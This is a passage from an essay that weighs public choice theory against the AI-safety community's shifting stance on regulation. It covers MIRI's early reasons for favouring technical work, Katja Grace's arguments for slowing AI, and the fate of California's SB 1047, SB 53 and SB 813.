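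| Timing | Yudkowsky and colleagues | 2010 | AI could improve faster than policy-makers can respond |
| Timing | Yudkowsky | May 2013 | Nobody yet knows how to build a safe AI, so research comes first |
| Timing | Muehlhauser | 2013 | AI may arrive without visible warning |
| Timing | Yudkowsky | October 2013 | Small AI disasters won't come first and alert people to the danger |
| Comparative advantage | Yudkowsky | 2008 | Raising $100 million is easier than changing world politics |
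| Comparative advantage | Muehlhauser | October 2013 | Nobody else will start the technical work |
| Comparative advantage | Muehlhauser | October 2013 | Only technical work can answer some strategic questions |
| Comparative advantage | Muehlhauser | October 2013 | Technical problems attract abler people |
| Comparative advantage | Muehlhauser | October 2013 | Academics take technical research more seriously |
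| Comparative advantage | Muehlhauser | October 2013 | Other groups now do the institute's other work |
| Comparative advantage | MIRI | 2014 | University groups are good at outreach, and AI researchers want technical problems |
| Risk of backfire | Yudkowsky | October 2013 | Politicians might fund AI against terrorists without understanding Friendly AI |
| Bad coordination | Yudkowsky | 2008 | One careless project could cause a catastrophe even if most people obey the law |
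| Bad coordination | Yudkowsky and colleagues | 2010 | A treaty would be hard to enforce |
| Bad coordination | Sinick | September 2013 | A risk may be no agency's job |
| No cause given | Muehlhauser | 2013 | Elites often fail to act on warnings |
| No cause given | Yudkowsky | October 2013 | Civilization isn't handling the problem |
| No cause given | Yudkowsky | October 2013 | A president would no longer act on a scientist's letter |

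None of the 22 reasons is that officials would put their own interests first. At least 19 of the reasons would be just as strong if every official were honest and public-spirited. Public choice may have influenced the other three, because Yudkowsky had known the argument about bureaucrats' careers since 2007. But he told his critics that he had no theory, and he was contradicting them so openly that he had little reason to hide one.

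Public choice economists also study bad coordination, so a more generous count would include it. But the institute's staff did not need Olson's work to learn that treaties are hard to enforce. People who worried about nuclear weapons had thought about arms races for decades, and Shulman's 2009 paper has "Arms Control" in its title.

The number of reasons of each type doesn't show how important they are. Muehlhauser gave five of the seven reasons about comparative advantage in a single answer, while Yudkowsky's choice depended mainly on his belief that one AI could suddenly outgrow everything else. If that belief was wrong, much of his case for a local strategy fails, and his 2008 chapter recommends switching to a majoritarian strategy in that case.

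The staff also worried that technical work could backfire. Muehlhauser told the critics that others could use Friendly AI research to build AGI, so some of it might have to stay secret. The table omits this concern because it is, if anything, an argument for policy work rather than against it.

Comparative advantage also tends to reinforce itself, because an organisation that does mathematics hires mathematicians. When the institute turned to policy in 2024, a reader of *MIRI 2024 mission and strategy update* wondered whether staff recruited largely for technical skill could make the change.

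### Bostrom and the case for governments

Other people who worried about AI proposed a larger role for governments. In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom proposed a framework for international action against threats to humanity's survival. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he argued that rival projects should collaborate to avoid racing each other at the expense of safety, and that everyone should share in the benefits, though much of the book is about the technical problem of controlling an AI. Grant Wilson, a lawyer, argued in 2013 for an international treaty on dangerous new technologies, including AI. In 2014, Bostrom, Ord and five colleagues called for global research and monitoring in a policy brief, *Unprecedented Technological Risks*.

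The most useful comparison is with Bostrom, who had met much the same libertarians as Yudkowsky, and the same George Mason economist, Robin Hanson, through the extropians and Overcoming Bias, but still thought governments worth addressing. He also ran an institute at Oxford, and a minister might answer a letter from there. MIRI was a small charity whose best-known researcher had no degree. Muehlhauser could leave outreach to other groups partly because Bostrom's institute was already doing it.

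## The argument over slowing AI down

MIRI left dealing with governments to people like Bostrom for most of the next decade, but the technical work it chose instead went badly. In December 2020 its executive director, Nate Soares, wrote that the research push it had begun in 2017 had "largely failed", and the *MIRI 2024 mission and strategy update* repeats that judgment. A year after Soares's statement, Yudkowsky called the outlook "incredibly grim". If researchers couldn't make AI safe in time, the obvious alternative was to ask governments to slow its development, and from 2021 people in the community argued about whether that was worth trying.

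### Is civilization adequate?

In late 2021 MIRI published a series of long conversations between Yudkowsky and other AI researchers, mostly about how hard alignment would be and how suddenly AI would improve. In the discussion that followed, a commenter suggested that people's disagreements about strategy depended heavily on the question "is civilization generally adequate or not?" The commenter broke this into smaller questions. Would the big AI companies realise that their work might end the world, and would they have any process for handling it? Would government regulation make such a disaster more or less likely? How many sensible people were thinking about AGI at all?

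A researcher at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, answered the questions but said that disagreements about how intelligence works mattered far more. The researcher expected regulation to do more good than harm because AI companies mainly trade speed against safety, and even "random" regulations were unlikely to make them faster.

The researcher had little faith in officials. In the same reply, the researcher called civilization "pretty pathetic at doing good things" compared with what it could do, and complained that decision-makers often choose actions they could know to be bad because they look good to whoever is judging them. Hanson had written much the same about politicians in 2009. Someone can therefore be fairly cynical about government and still want it to regulate AI, as long as the aim is delay.

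The researcher saw two exceptions. A rule that made companies publish their research, or weakened their trade secrets, might speed up their rivals. And if military races to build AGI counted as government intervention, the researcher leaned towards expecting net harm, though without much confidence. The researcher said these views might change in response to a theory of government that explained seat-belt rules and property taxes as well as the response to Covid. Public choice economists claim to have such a theory, but the researcher didn't mention it in the reply.

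### A prior from public choice

Brundage (2022), who worked on policy at OpenAI, argued in *Why AGI timeline research/discourse might be overrated* that people were putting too much effort into forecasting when AGI would arrive, since most useful actions were the same whatever the date. One of those actions was "getting serious AI regulation started in earnest".

One commenter called this "plausibly a bad idea". The commenter thought regulation could help only by slowing the whole field down, and that even this might not be worth the effect on how machine learning researchers talked about AI risk. This objection doesn't depend on what officials want. A second commenter agreed about regulation, but on the grounds that "our general prior should look like public choice theory". In this commenter's view, regulations tend to drift from their original purpose, usually towards rent seeking, and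 to have more unintended consequences than people predict. The commenter accepted that some would pass a cost-benefit test but wanted very high standards before anyone started. Another reader asked for more explanation because the reasoning seemed "non-obvious".

This appeal to the economists is as plain as any in these exchanges, but it is one person's six-sentence comment in a thread. It shows that the argument was available by 2022, but not that many people relied on it.

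The commenter was using "prior" in the proper sense, so evidence about a particular law should be able to outweigh it. A sceptic who would oppose a law whatever the evidence showed is not using a prior. If only 30 percent of new regulations did more good than harm, and careful analysts approved 80 percent of the good ones and 30 percent of the bad ones, their approval of a new AI law would raise the chance that it is good from 30 to 53 percent.

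The 30 percent figure also depends on what counts as good. A delayed drug or a cancelled reactor counts as a loss in an ordinary cost-benefit test, but someone who thinks the product might kill everybody could see the delay as the main benefit.

### Ten reasons for not trying

*Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) collects the reasons Katja Grace had come across for not trying to slow AI down. Three came from a post by Scott Alexander, and she had heard the other seven elsewhere. Grace had blogged alongside Hanson, so she would probably have recognised a public choice argument if her friends had made one. The table lists the ten reasons with her answers.

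| Reason for not slowing AI down | Grace's answer |
|---|---|
| A less careful country or company would win the race | If losing control of AI is likely enough, nobody gains by racing |
| Nobody can coordinate the whole world | Countries often converge on caution without a treaty |
| It would betray friends who work at AI companies | They don't want to destroy the world either, and outsiders could do the asking |
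| Everyone would die a few years later anyway | A few years allow more research and a change in public opinion |
| Too many people would need convincing | Strangers often find the worry reasonable, and ten heads of laboratories might be enough |
| Humanity would never build powerful AI | Delays usually end |
| Faster progress is safer, for example because it is smoother | This could go either way |
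| Some methods cost too much, such as refusing jobs at AI companies | Good people in the room may matter less than they think |
| Advanced AI would reduce other threats to humanity | She hadn't heard this one recently |
| Regulators don't understand advanced AI | Slowing a field down takes little understanding |

Only the last reason is about regulators, and it is that they are ignorant about advanced AI. Grace noted that everybody else is ignorant about it too, partly because it doesn't exist yet. She did not list the claim that officials would put their careers or budgets first, or end up serving the industry.

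The nearest thing to such a claim is a remark she quotes from the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, who expected regulation to fail because politicians, voters, lobbyists and businesses all like technology that creates jobs and cures diseases. His argument is about political incentives, but it is closer to Caplan's than to Stigler's because the politicians in it are giving the public what it wants.

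Grace warned that she saw the community through "a one-person window", and people in Washington may have heard other arguments. She also suspected that people had unstated motives. Some hoped AI would arrive in time to save them from dying of old age, some disliked conflict or didn't want to look like Luddites, and others found building a mind too interesting to give up. These motives would discourage a campaign for regulation even if every regulator acted in the public interest.

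She thought people were also applying a double standard. They had worked on the technical problem for a decade and a half even though it was absurdly ambitious, but they treated the difficulty of political coordination as a reason to stop thinking about it. If Yudkowsky had been as easily discouraged about alignment in 2005, she wrote, he would have given up.

### Too much caution as good news

Critics of government often cite the FDA's delays as evidence of failure. Grace used similar cases to show that governments can hold back a valuable technology. She wrote that the FDA banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the disease was killing 500,000 people a year worldwide. Her other examples of technologies slowed by concern about safety or ethics include nuclear power, fracking, genetically modified food and geoengineering.

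Human cloning is probably her best case. A country that allowed the cloning or genetic improvement of people might gain an advantage over others, yet hardly any country has pursued either, even without an explicit agreement. China imprisoned a scientist who edited the genes of babies.

Grace concluded that economic pressure to develop a technology is weaker than people assume. Even without opposition, useful inventions can go undeveloped for years. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939.

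She then used the same evidence to answer the complaint about regulators' ignorance. Regulators would have to understand a particular kind of research to speed it up, but badly designed rules usually slow many things down, and stopping a car takes much less knowledge than making it run well. She tentatively expected even poorly aimed efforts to slow AI down overall. A supporter of regulation made the same point in a debate on LessWrong, writing that if regulators mostly impede production, then "we want to impede production".

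This reverses the usual lesson of public choice, but it uses only part of the theory. An official who fears blame for visible disasters will be slow to approve new products, which is what Grace wanted. But a captured official will be lenient with the companies she oversees, so the delays may never happen. Grace's list includes nuclear power and fracking, so rich industries don't always get their way. However, fracking went ahead in much of the United States while several European countries banned it, so caution about a technology in one place may do little to stop it elsewhere.

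Her list also covers only technologies that caution has slowed and omits the dangerous ones that governments tried and failed to slow. It therefore shows that delay is possible, but not how likely it is for AI.

Another objection is that clumsy rules might slow safety research more than they slow AI. *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk* illustrates this with an imaginary conversation at an AI company. A researcher has spent two months looking into a danger she suspects, a colleague has spent another month on it, and neither has found anything. Her manager tells her to drop it and work on complying with a new safety law, or lose her job. The post also predicts that regulators will favour whatever the state can easily inspect, which may not be what makes an AI safe.

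The size of this effect can determine whether a delay helps. Suppose dangerous AI is 8 years away and researchers need 10 years to make it safe, so they will be 2 years late. A law delays the AI by 4 years, to 12, but takes up a third of the researchers' time. Their work now takes 15 years, and they will be 3 years late. If the law had taken up only a tenth of their time, they would have finished in just over 11 years, almost a year before the AI arrived. Grace is right that a regulator can slow a field down without understanding it, but the regulator needs some knowledge of what safety researchers do to avoid slowing them down too.

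### When is it a race?

Grace gave more space to the fear of losing a race than to regulators. She began with a game between two players who each own 10 units of wealth and can build a weapon for 1 unit. A player who builds alone takes everything the other owns and ends up 9 units better off. Building is then the best choice whatever the other player does, which is what people usually mean by an arms race.

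She then added a chance that building destroys everything, whether one player builds or both do. When that chance is 50 percent, a player who builds alone expects to lose 1 unit. If both build, each expects to lose 6. A player who holds back while the other builds loses 10. With these payoffs, each player does best by doing what the other does.

Grace worked out only a few cases, but her payoffs give exact limits. Let p be the chance of disaster. Building alone is worth

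9(1 − p) − 11p = 9 − 20p

which is positive only when p is below 45 percent. If the other player is already building, joining in is worth −1 − 10p and holding back is worth −10, so joining in pays as long as p is below 90 percent. Below 45 percent the players are in an arms race, between 45 and 90 percent each should copy the other, and above 90 percent neither should ever build.

The typical machine learning researcher in the surveys Grace cites put the chance of human extinction from AI at 5 to 10 percent. Under her payoffs, that looks like an arms race. But she invented those payoffs, and she noted that extinction is much more than ten times as bad as the cost of building. If each player loses 1,000 units in a disaster, being the first to build is no longer worthwhile once p passes about 0.9 percent. The upper limit stays at 90 percent, because in this game a second builder adds no danger.

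Over most of the range, the players are like the users of the worse website in *Inadequate Equilibria*. Both would prefer that nobody built, and each would hold back if sure that the other would too. A treaty could give them that assurance even if the officials running it were not unusually wise, as long as inspectors could tell whether anyone was building.

Grace also tried a more detailed model in which players divide their effort between safety and speed. In one version, an unsafe AGI has only a 7 percent chance of causing doom and the other side is racing as fast as it can. The best response is still to put all effort into safety, because half the benefit of that work goes to the opponent, who will win the race. She didn't think the model was very good, but she thought it was better than the intuition that one should always hurry if a rival is hurrying.

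### Yudkowsky and his institute turn to politics

In March 2023, Yudkowsky called in *Time* magazine for an indefinite worldwide ban on new large training runs, the long computations that produce the most powerful AI models. The next day, an interviewer asked him why he had bothered, since governments were unlikely to agree. Yudkowsky said he had thought so too and had assumed the idea had "no popular support." He said that "maybe" he had assumed incorrectly, because his friends kept telling him that people outside the technology industry were open to it.

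He was talking about the public. When the interviewer asked whether anyone in government had contacted him and seemed to broadly understand the problem, he said no. He still expected everyone to die, but he thought it would be foolish not to say what ought to be done.

The same year, MIRI adopted a new main aim, an international agreement to halt progress towards AI more capable than people, and expected to prioritise policy and communications over research. According to the *MIRI 2024 mission and strategy update*, it did so because it had lost hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and because its attempts to explain the danger had gone better than it expected. It had previously put more hope in technical work because an international agreement seemed obviously difficult to get and enforce.

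Several events in 2023 had encouraged MIRI's staff. The AI models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more impressive than some of them had expected, which made the danger seem closer. Leading AI scientists and the heads of three AI companies signed a statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. At a forum in the US Senate, the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, opened by asking attendees for their probability of doom, while senators and their staff took notes. MIRI would not have predicted this at the start of the year.

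The staff didn't all agree. Lisa Thiergart wrote in a footnote that research was still MIRI's comparative advantage in the medium to long term. Muehlhauser had also used this argument in 2013, and the staff still knew more about mathematics than about how Congress worked. Thiergart expected more from influencing decision-makers at AI companies than from hoping for substantial regulation within one to three years.

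### Which beliefs changed?

If MIRI had stayed out of politics because it distrusted officials, we would expect it to have explained in 2023 why it now trusted them more. It did say that policymakers had been more receptive than it expected and that their responses had been "pretty reasonable". In 2013, by contrast, Yudkowsky had thought the danger from AI was beyond the government's understanding. His institute had therefore raised its opinion of what officials could understand, but that isn't evidence that it thought them any less selfish.

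MIRI still had a low opinion of the political process. In its May 2024 communications strategy, it feared that lawmakers would reduce most of the relevant legislation to "ineffective compromises". It thought they would pass strong enough laws only if they understood that AI would otherwise kill everyone, "including their children". An earlier footnote had warned that regulators might struggle to tell when it was safe to start again.

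The strategy treats officials as ignorant in the sense of the bridge example, since MIRI assumes that an inspector who understood the danger would act. It also relies on officials' self-interest. MIRI wanted to reach the general public because elected policymakers "want to please their constituents", so more public demand would make regulation more likely. This reasoning resembles Downs's, and MIRI offered it as a reason to go into politics.

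A reader objected to Muehlhauser in 2013 that an official who fully understands the danger may still gain little by acting alone, and the same objection applies to this plan. Voters who demand action could change that by rewarding her for it. MIRI may therefore have understated the value of persuading the public and overstated the value of persuading officials in private.

The larger change was in MIRI's opinion of alignment. In a reply to readers of the *MIRI 2024 mission and strategy update*, someone answering for MIRI wrote that they would "indeed be much less gung-ho about government intervention" if they didn't believe that researchers would fail to solve alignment in time. The reply didn't mention the character of officials.

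Someone can switch from favouring technical work to favouring policy work because a single estimate falls. If they give technical work a 5 percent chance of preventing disaster and policy work a 2 percent chance, lowering the first figure to 1 percent makes policy work the better choice, even if their opinion of politicians hasn't improved. MIRI described its position similarly, saying that its policy efforts were very unlikely to succeed but that every other plan it knew of was less likely to.

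The same reasoning can explain why other people stayed sceptical. On the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter attributed the neglect of political remedies to "strong Libertarian beliefs" among people working on AI risk around San Francisco. Another replied that opinions about regulation might follow from opinions about alignment. Someone who expects alignment to be fairly easy and AGI to be some way off has more reason to fear that a bad law will spoil a good outcome.

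Both explanations could be true of different people. If libertarian beliefs are the cause, someone who becomes more pessimistic about alignment should still oppose regulation, whereas the other explanation predicts a change of mind. Yudkowsky told readers in 2007 that he started out as a libertarian, and by 2023 he was asking for a worldwide ban.

### Public choice after the turn

As support for regulation grew, its opponents began to use public choice more openly. *AI regulation is unsafe*, an April 2024 post, accepts that private companies may develop AI too fast, but argues that this alone doesn't justify government involvement. Justifying it would also require a reason to think governments could reliably improve matters, and the post doubts there is one, given their incentives for "myopia, military competition, and rent-seeking". This is Buchanan's complaint about comparing real markets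 with idealised politics, applied to AI.

Richard Ngo, who had debated Yudkowsky in the 2021 conversations, commented under *AI regulation is unsafe* that supporters of regulation had not thought much about how regulatory capture might increase the risk from AI. He had seen little writing about it, and it rarely came up unless he raised it. If he was right, a standard part of public choice theory was still missing from most of the debate even after MIRI had turned to policy.

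He also objected to justifying a terrible policy by saying that the alternative is doom. Someone who is almost sure of disaster may be wrong, and in that case a bad law could reduce what had been a good chance of survival. This is a fair warning to MIRI, whose case for policy work rests partly on the weakness of every other plan. The objection is weaker against a measure that a later government could easily undo, such as preparing the legal and technical means to stop a dangerous project.

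By this time some sceptics felt they were the outsiders. One poster on the Effective Altruism Forum shared *John Cochrane on why regulation is the wrong tool for AI* without knowing whether Cochrane, an economist who opposes extensive regulation of AI, was correct. The poster wrote that AI governance had risen so fast in status among effective altruists that they seldom dealt with criticisms like Cochrane's.

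One supporter of regulation replied that effective altruists who work on AI policy are themselves a small, organised interest group, competing with more selfish groups for influence over the same laws. If concentrated groups tend to win, as Olson argued, a well-organised group with a public purpose might win too. But it would have to outspend or outlast the AI companies, and Olson gives no reason to expect that.

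*My thoughts on the social response to AI risk* assumes instead that governments will probably regulate AI substantially whatever the community does. If so, an extra campaigner changes little by demanding regulation, and can do more by making sure it is thoughtful and well targeted. This is close to Hanson's advice to pull the rope sideways. It also limits Grace's argument, because the regulator's understanding matters much more once the choice is between a good law and a bad one.

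In July 2026 AI laboratories joined the argument by endorsing a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Their support is hard to interpret, because two theories predict it. In Grace's game, a company that would slow down only if its rivals did has good reason to welcome a common pace. In Stigler's theory, companies may instead want rules that slow everyone because such rules can protect established firms from newcomers, as licences did for the airlines. The details of any rules that follow should help to distinguish the two motives. A company that wants assurance that its rivals will slow down should accept inspection of its own largest projects, while one that wants protection will prefer requirements that only a large company can afford to meet.

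## California's SB 1047 and the predicted behaviour of an AI regulator

In February 2024, the California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, a bill to prevent catastrophes caused by the most powerful AI models. Early versions would have created a small agency, the Frontier Model Division, to oversee the companies that built these models. Dean Ball, a researcher at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, predicted step by step how the agency would go wrong. Most earlier public choice arguments had been about AI regulators in general, but his was about a specific proposed agency with listed duties.

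### What the bill required

The bill began partly with a visitor to Wiener's office. *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*, on Scott Alexander's current blog, Astral Codex Ten, describes a woman who hadn't known that states had senators and who worked out her pitch in the car on the way there. A few months later she learned that Wiener had taken it seriously. In 2013 Yudkowsky had doubted that a president would still act on a scientist's letter, but in this case a state senator acted on a visitor's hastily prepared pitch.

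Wiener amended the bill many times. In the version of 5 June 2024, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations and cost more than $100 million. Before training one, a developer had to protect it from theft, make sure it could be shut down quickly, and write a safety plan. The plan had to provide "reasonable assurance" that the model could not help anyone cause mass casualties, for example with a biological weapon, or do $500 million of damage by cyberattack. If the model could, the plan had to show that its safeguards would prevent any unreasonable risk of such harm.

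The bill required a senior officer of the company to certify its compliance each year, under penalty of perjury, and gave the company 72 hours to report a safety incident. The state's attorney general could sue for up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training for a first violation and 30 percent for a later one. For a model trained with $100 million of computing power, those limits were $10 million and $30 million. According to The Nation (2024), the bill applied to anybody doing business in California, so a company could not escape it by moving its offices.

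The Frontier Model Division would have reviewed the certificates, published summaries of them, advised the attorney general on violations and issued safety standards. It could not have approved or blocked a model. Companies would have paid for the division through fees that could not exceed its reasonable costs, and it could have spent the money only with the Legislature's permission.

### Ball's forecast

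Ball made his argument in *The Political Economy of AI Regulation*, a 2024 post in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional. He started by assuming that within 10 to 20 years AI would threaten the incomes of well-connected groups such as doctors, lawyers and teachers, and that those groups could pressure regulators, directly or through politicians.

He then asked the reader to imagine working at the division. If AI models were helping terrorists, the FBI would take over. Otherwise the division would have little to do except file certificates, and a new agency wants to prove its value. In his scenario, parents start teaching their children at home with AI, public schools lose pupils, and the teachers' unions raise the alarm. The AI tutors run on the same models that the division oversees, so legislators ask it to investigate. Its budget may be at risk if it refuses.

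An official would reread the company's filing and reconsider whether its assurance was "reasonable". She would write a stern letter, or the state would sue. In the next session, grateful legislators would give the division more authority and staff.

| Step in Ball's argument | Nearest theory | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| The division has little to do | None | Dangerous models are rare, or other agencies deal with them |
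| Its staff look for ways to prove their value | Budget maximisation | Officials gain from a larger agency |
| Teachers' unions press legislators to act | Olson's concentrated benefits | AI tutors take enough pupils to cost teachers their jobs |
| The division turns its safety powers on AI tutors | Capture, by a group it doesn't oversee | The legal standard is vague enough to stretch |
| Legislators reward it with powers and staff | Budget maximisation | Legislators want more oversight and can get someone else to pay |

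The closest parallel to Ball's scenario is Stigler's evidence on truck weights, in which railways apparently used state law to hold back a cheaper rival. If Ball is right, teachers would have used the division to hold back AI tutors. This would not be regulatory capture in the usual sense, because the division would not have overseen teachers.

The bill's limit on fees would have prevented a chief who wanted a surplus, as in Niskanen's revised model, from charging companies more than the work cost. But a chief who wanted the largest total budget could have carried out twice as many reviews and billed for them all. The Legislature could still have stopped her from spending the money, but it would have had less reason to economise when AI companies were paying.

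Ball also warned that the division could change "at will" the amount of computing power that brought a fine-tuned model (an existing model trained further) under its control. This was an exaggeration, because a version of the bill from that summer, quoted in Hyperdimensional, let the division do this only by adopting a regulation, and only from 2027. But he was right that officials could have widened the law's reach without a vote of the Legislature.

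Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, introduced Ball as a research fellow at George Mason's Mercatus Center when it interviewed him about the bill's defeat. The 2024 post never mentions public choice. A year later, in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) called public choice "a useful lens" for thinking about an AI regulator, cited Stigler's 1971 article and *The Calculus of Consent*, and thanked Tyler Cowen. None of this makes him a rationalist, but it links Buchanan to an argument about AI policy much more directly than anything in the record of MIRI's decisions.

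The 2025 paper also gives a reason to doubt that the division would have grown. Ball feared that Congress would systematically under-fund an AI agency, as he thought it had under-funded the bureau that enforces export controls on AI chips. Both predictions can be true, because a federal agency funded by taxes may run short of money while a state agency funded by fees grows, but Niskanen's model by itself predicts only the growth.

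### What if the dangers are real?

Ball's forecast is most worrying if catastrophic risks stay rare. He wrote in 2024 that models kept improving without producing the dangers people had called imminent for years. If those dangers never came, he said, the state would have employed two dozen "LLM police" for nothing.

One commenter on Hyperdimensional accepted nearly all of this and still supported the bill, writing that they already expected regulatory capture and thought it a reasonable trade for protection against catastrophe. Suppose an agency like the one Ball describes would do $5 billion of harm over ten years by obstructing useful AI. It would be worth having if it also cut the chance of a $1 trillion disaster by one percentage point, which would save $10 billion on average. If it cut the chance by only a tenth of a point, it would save $1 billion, and California would be better off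 without it.

Ball answered that he probably couldn't persuade someone who expected capture and didn't mind it, but many people, including Wiener, seemed to think the bill had little or no downside. This is a fair reply to Wiener, but it doesn't address the reader, who disagrees with Ball about the size of the danger. By June 2026, one of the companies concerned had sided with the reader. Dario Amodei, now the head of Anthropic, wrote that risks he had once considered abstract were "clearly here".

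Another commenter argued that an AI scandal was likely sooner or later and that, without an agency to respond, politicians would write a broader and worse law in a panic. Ball called this a reasonable concern but thought there were much cheaper ways to prepare than a permanent agency.

The commenter compares the agency with a feasible alternative, as public choice requires. If a modest agency created now would do 4 units of harm and a law passed later in a panic would do 10, waiting is better only when the chance of a panic is below 40 percent. That assumes the agency would prevent the later law. Legislators might instead respond to the scandal by giving the agency all the powers in that law, and Californians would then suffer both harms.

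A third reader asked what was wrong with checking whether an AI that teaches children is biased, or whether it would tell them how to make a bomb. Ball treats such questions as pretexts. Some would be, but a parent with no stake in teachers' wages might want the answers too. To prove that the unions had misused the division, a critic would first have to decide which of its questions served the public.

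### The division disappears

Ball's forecast was never tested, because Wiener dropped the division before the bill passed. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) describes it as a feature of earlier drafts only. According to AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, the final text let the Government Operations Agency, an existing department, reset the computing thresholds from 2027, and before then covered a fine-tuned model only if it cost at least $10 million. LegiPlex's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* also lists a new Board of Frontier Models inside that agency. Companies would have had to hire an outside auditor every year and send a statement of compliance to the attorney general.

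The change met Ball's main complaint, about creating people who do nothing all day but regulate advanced AI models. He had told a reader that the attorney general was a better choice for narrow interventions. An attorney general has plenty of other work, so he doesn't need to go looking for AI cases. This removed the second step of Ball's argument but not the third, because California's voters elect their attorney general, and a teachers' union can ask him for a lawsuit as easily as it can ask a legislator.

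The California Legislature passed the bill at the end of August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. He objected that it applied strict standards to large models regardless of whether they were used in high-risk settings. He also warned that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous.

Newsom's second objection was to a gap that the bill's critics had helped to create. Early versions of SB 1047 had a clause covering any model that could be expected to perform as well as the largest ones, whatever its size. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026) reports that political pressure led to the clause's removal by the summer of 2024. The law Newsom signed a year later also applied only to the most advanced and expensive systems, so the gap can't have been the whole reason for his veto.

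### Capture by the AI companies

A sceptical reader told Ball that the slippery slope could also lead to too little regulation. Technology companies, the reader argued, have political influence in California just as teachers' unions do, and could use lobbyists and donations to make sure that the division did nothing. Ball agreed that this was likely, since the companies would be paying the division's staff, and called it "textbook regulatory capture".

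He therefore expected the division to be too strict under pressure from unions and too lenient under pressure from AI companies. It could do both at once if it obstructed AI tutors while approving their makers' safety plans with little scrutiny. But if either side might capture the division, almost anything it did would be consistent with the theory, as with Peltzman's regulator with two audiences.

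*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) explains that AI companies may have the advantage because the technology changes quickly, a few firms control most of the resources, and those firms know far more than officials do. The paper describes policymakers who recognise their own ignorance and ask for help from experts who have an interest in the answer. Even without bribery, an honest official who takes advice from the only available experts may end up writing the rules those experts prefer.

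Kevin Wei and three colleagues looked for signs of this by interviewing 17 AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). The experts worried mainly that companies would bring about weak regulation or none, or would get policymakers to focus on some goals at the expense of others. In 15 of the 17 interviews, they said companies could get what they want through agenda-setting, which means influencing which problems officials discuss. Advocacy came up in 13 interviews, influence over academics in 10, and control of information in 9.

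These numbers reflect how people close to the subject think influence works, not how much influence there is. The interviewees were not a random sample, and none of them could know what a senator would have done without the lobbyists. The capture they feared also differs from Stigler's. His oil refiners and airlines wanted regulation because it kept rivals out, while the AI companies in these interviews mostly wanted to be left alone.

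### SB 53

In 2025 Wiener introduced a narrower bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September. According to Fortune (2025), the law makes large AI companies publish their plans for reducing catastrophic risks, report serious safety incidents, and protect employees who raise concerns. It created no AI regulator, and the attorney general enforces its penalties. Before the bill passed, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote in an analysis that incident reports would go to the state's emergency management office, normally within 15 days, and that the Department of Technology could advise the Legislature on which companies to cover.

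*Gavin Newsom signs first-in-nation AI safety law* (2025) reports that Wiener appealed directly to the main AI laboratories this time and based the bill on a report by experts Newsom had commissioned. Anthropic supported the bill near the end of the session, and neither OpenAI nor Meta publicly opposed it.

The strongest evidence of capture is that Wiener dropped a clause from SB 53 that would have made large developers hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they were following their own safety plans. It seems reasonable to think that independent audits serve the public interest, and removing them suited the companies, so the case meets most of Carpenter and Moss's test for capture. But no document discussed here shows which company, if any, asked for the change.

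The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis of a later bill, noted that several California bills had contained audit requirements and that none had become law. It concluded that the main obstacle was the lack of any system for deciding who was qualified to audit an AI. The committee took this diagnosis from a letter in which the California Chamber of Commerce and three technology trade groups opposed a bill on AI auditors, so officials were learning what the problem was from the people they proposed to regulate. The diagnosis may well be correct, since hardly anyone had audited an AI system by recognised standards.

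### Auditors instead of an agency

Ball had meanwhile proposed an alternative to the kind of agency he feared in a 2025 paper. The government would license several private bodies to certify AI developers. Developers could choose whether to take part and which body to use, and certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over users' misuse of their models. Ball's main objection to ordinary regulation was that it gives one agency a monopoly. Niskanen had made the same complaint about bureaus in 1968 and also recommended competition.

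Competition among private certifiers could weaken oversight, because they would compete for business from the companies they certify, which might prefer the most lenient one. Niskanen's bureaus, by contrast, would compete for the favour of a legislature that wanted good work at a low price. Ball recognised the danger of a race to the bottom and proposed safeguards against it.

Ball had defended this idea with public choice arguments, and in September 2026 California adopted a weaker version of it in two laws, SB 813 and AB 1405. His paper lists him as a fellow of Fathom, which sponsored SB 813. This doesn't show that he shaped the law, and he credits the idea of competing regulators mainly to Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark.

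The final text of *SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026) requires the Government Operations Agency to set criteria for "independent verification organizations", which will assess the risks of AI systems. Companies don't have to hire one. In a lawsuit over harm caused by an AI, the fact that an audit took place is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. This gives audited companies much less protection than Ball wanted to offer. From 2029, AB 1405 requires anyone who audits AI systems for compliance with state law to register.

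| Measure | New state body for AI safety | Outside audits |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, June 2024 version | Frontier Model Division | Where appropriate |
| SB 1047 as passed, August 2024 | Board of Frontier Models, in an existing agency | Required every year |
| SB 53, signed September 2025 | None | Not required |
| SB 813, June 2026 version | Seven-member commission | Voluntary |
| SB 813 and AB 1405, signed September 2026 | None | Voluntary, but auditors must register |

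Legislators had again proposed a new body and then dropped it. The commission in SB 813 would have had two members from businesses that develop or use AI and one to represent workers, so both groups in Ball's argument would have had seats. The Chamber of Commerce objected that the commission's seven members couldn't know enough to set standards for every industry, and the final law relies on working groups that must include engineers from competing AI companies. The argument that agencies naturally expand applies only once an agency exists, and opponents in California have been good at preventing new ones from being created.

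### Who wanted the 2026 laws?

Stigler's theory predicts that leading companies will support rules that burden smaller rivals. OpenAI did support both 2026 bills, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), while the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them because they might conflict with national standards. However, the audits are voluntary, so they can't keep newcomers out of the market.

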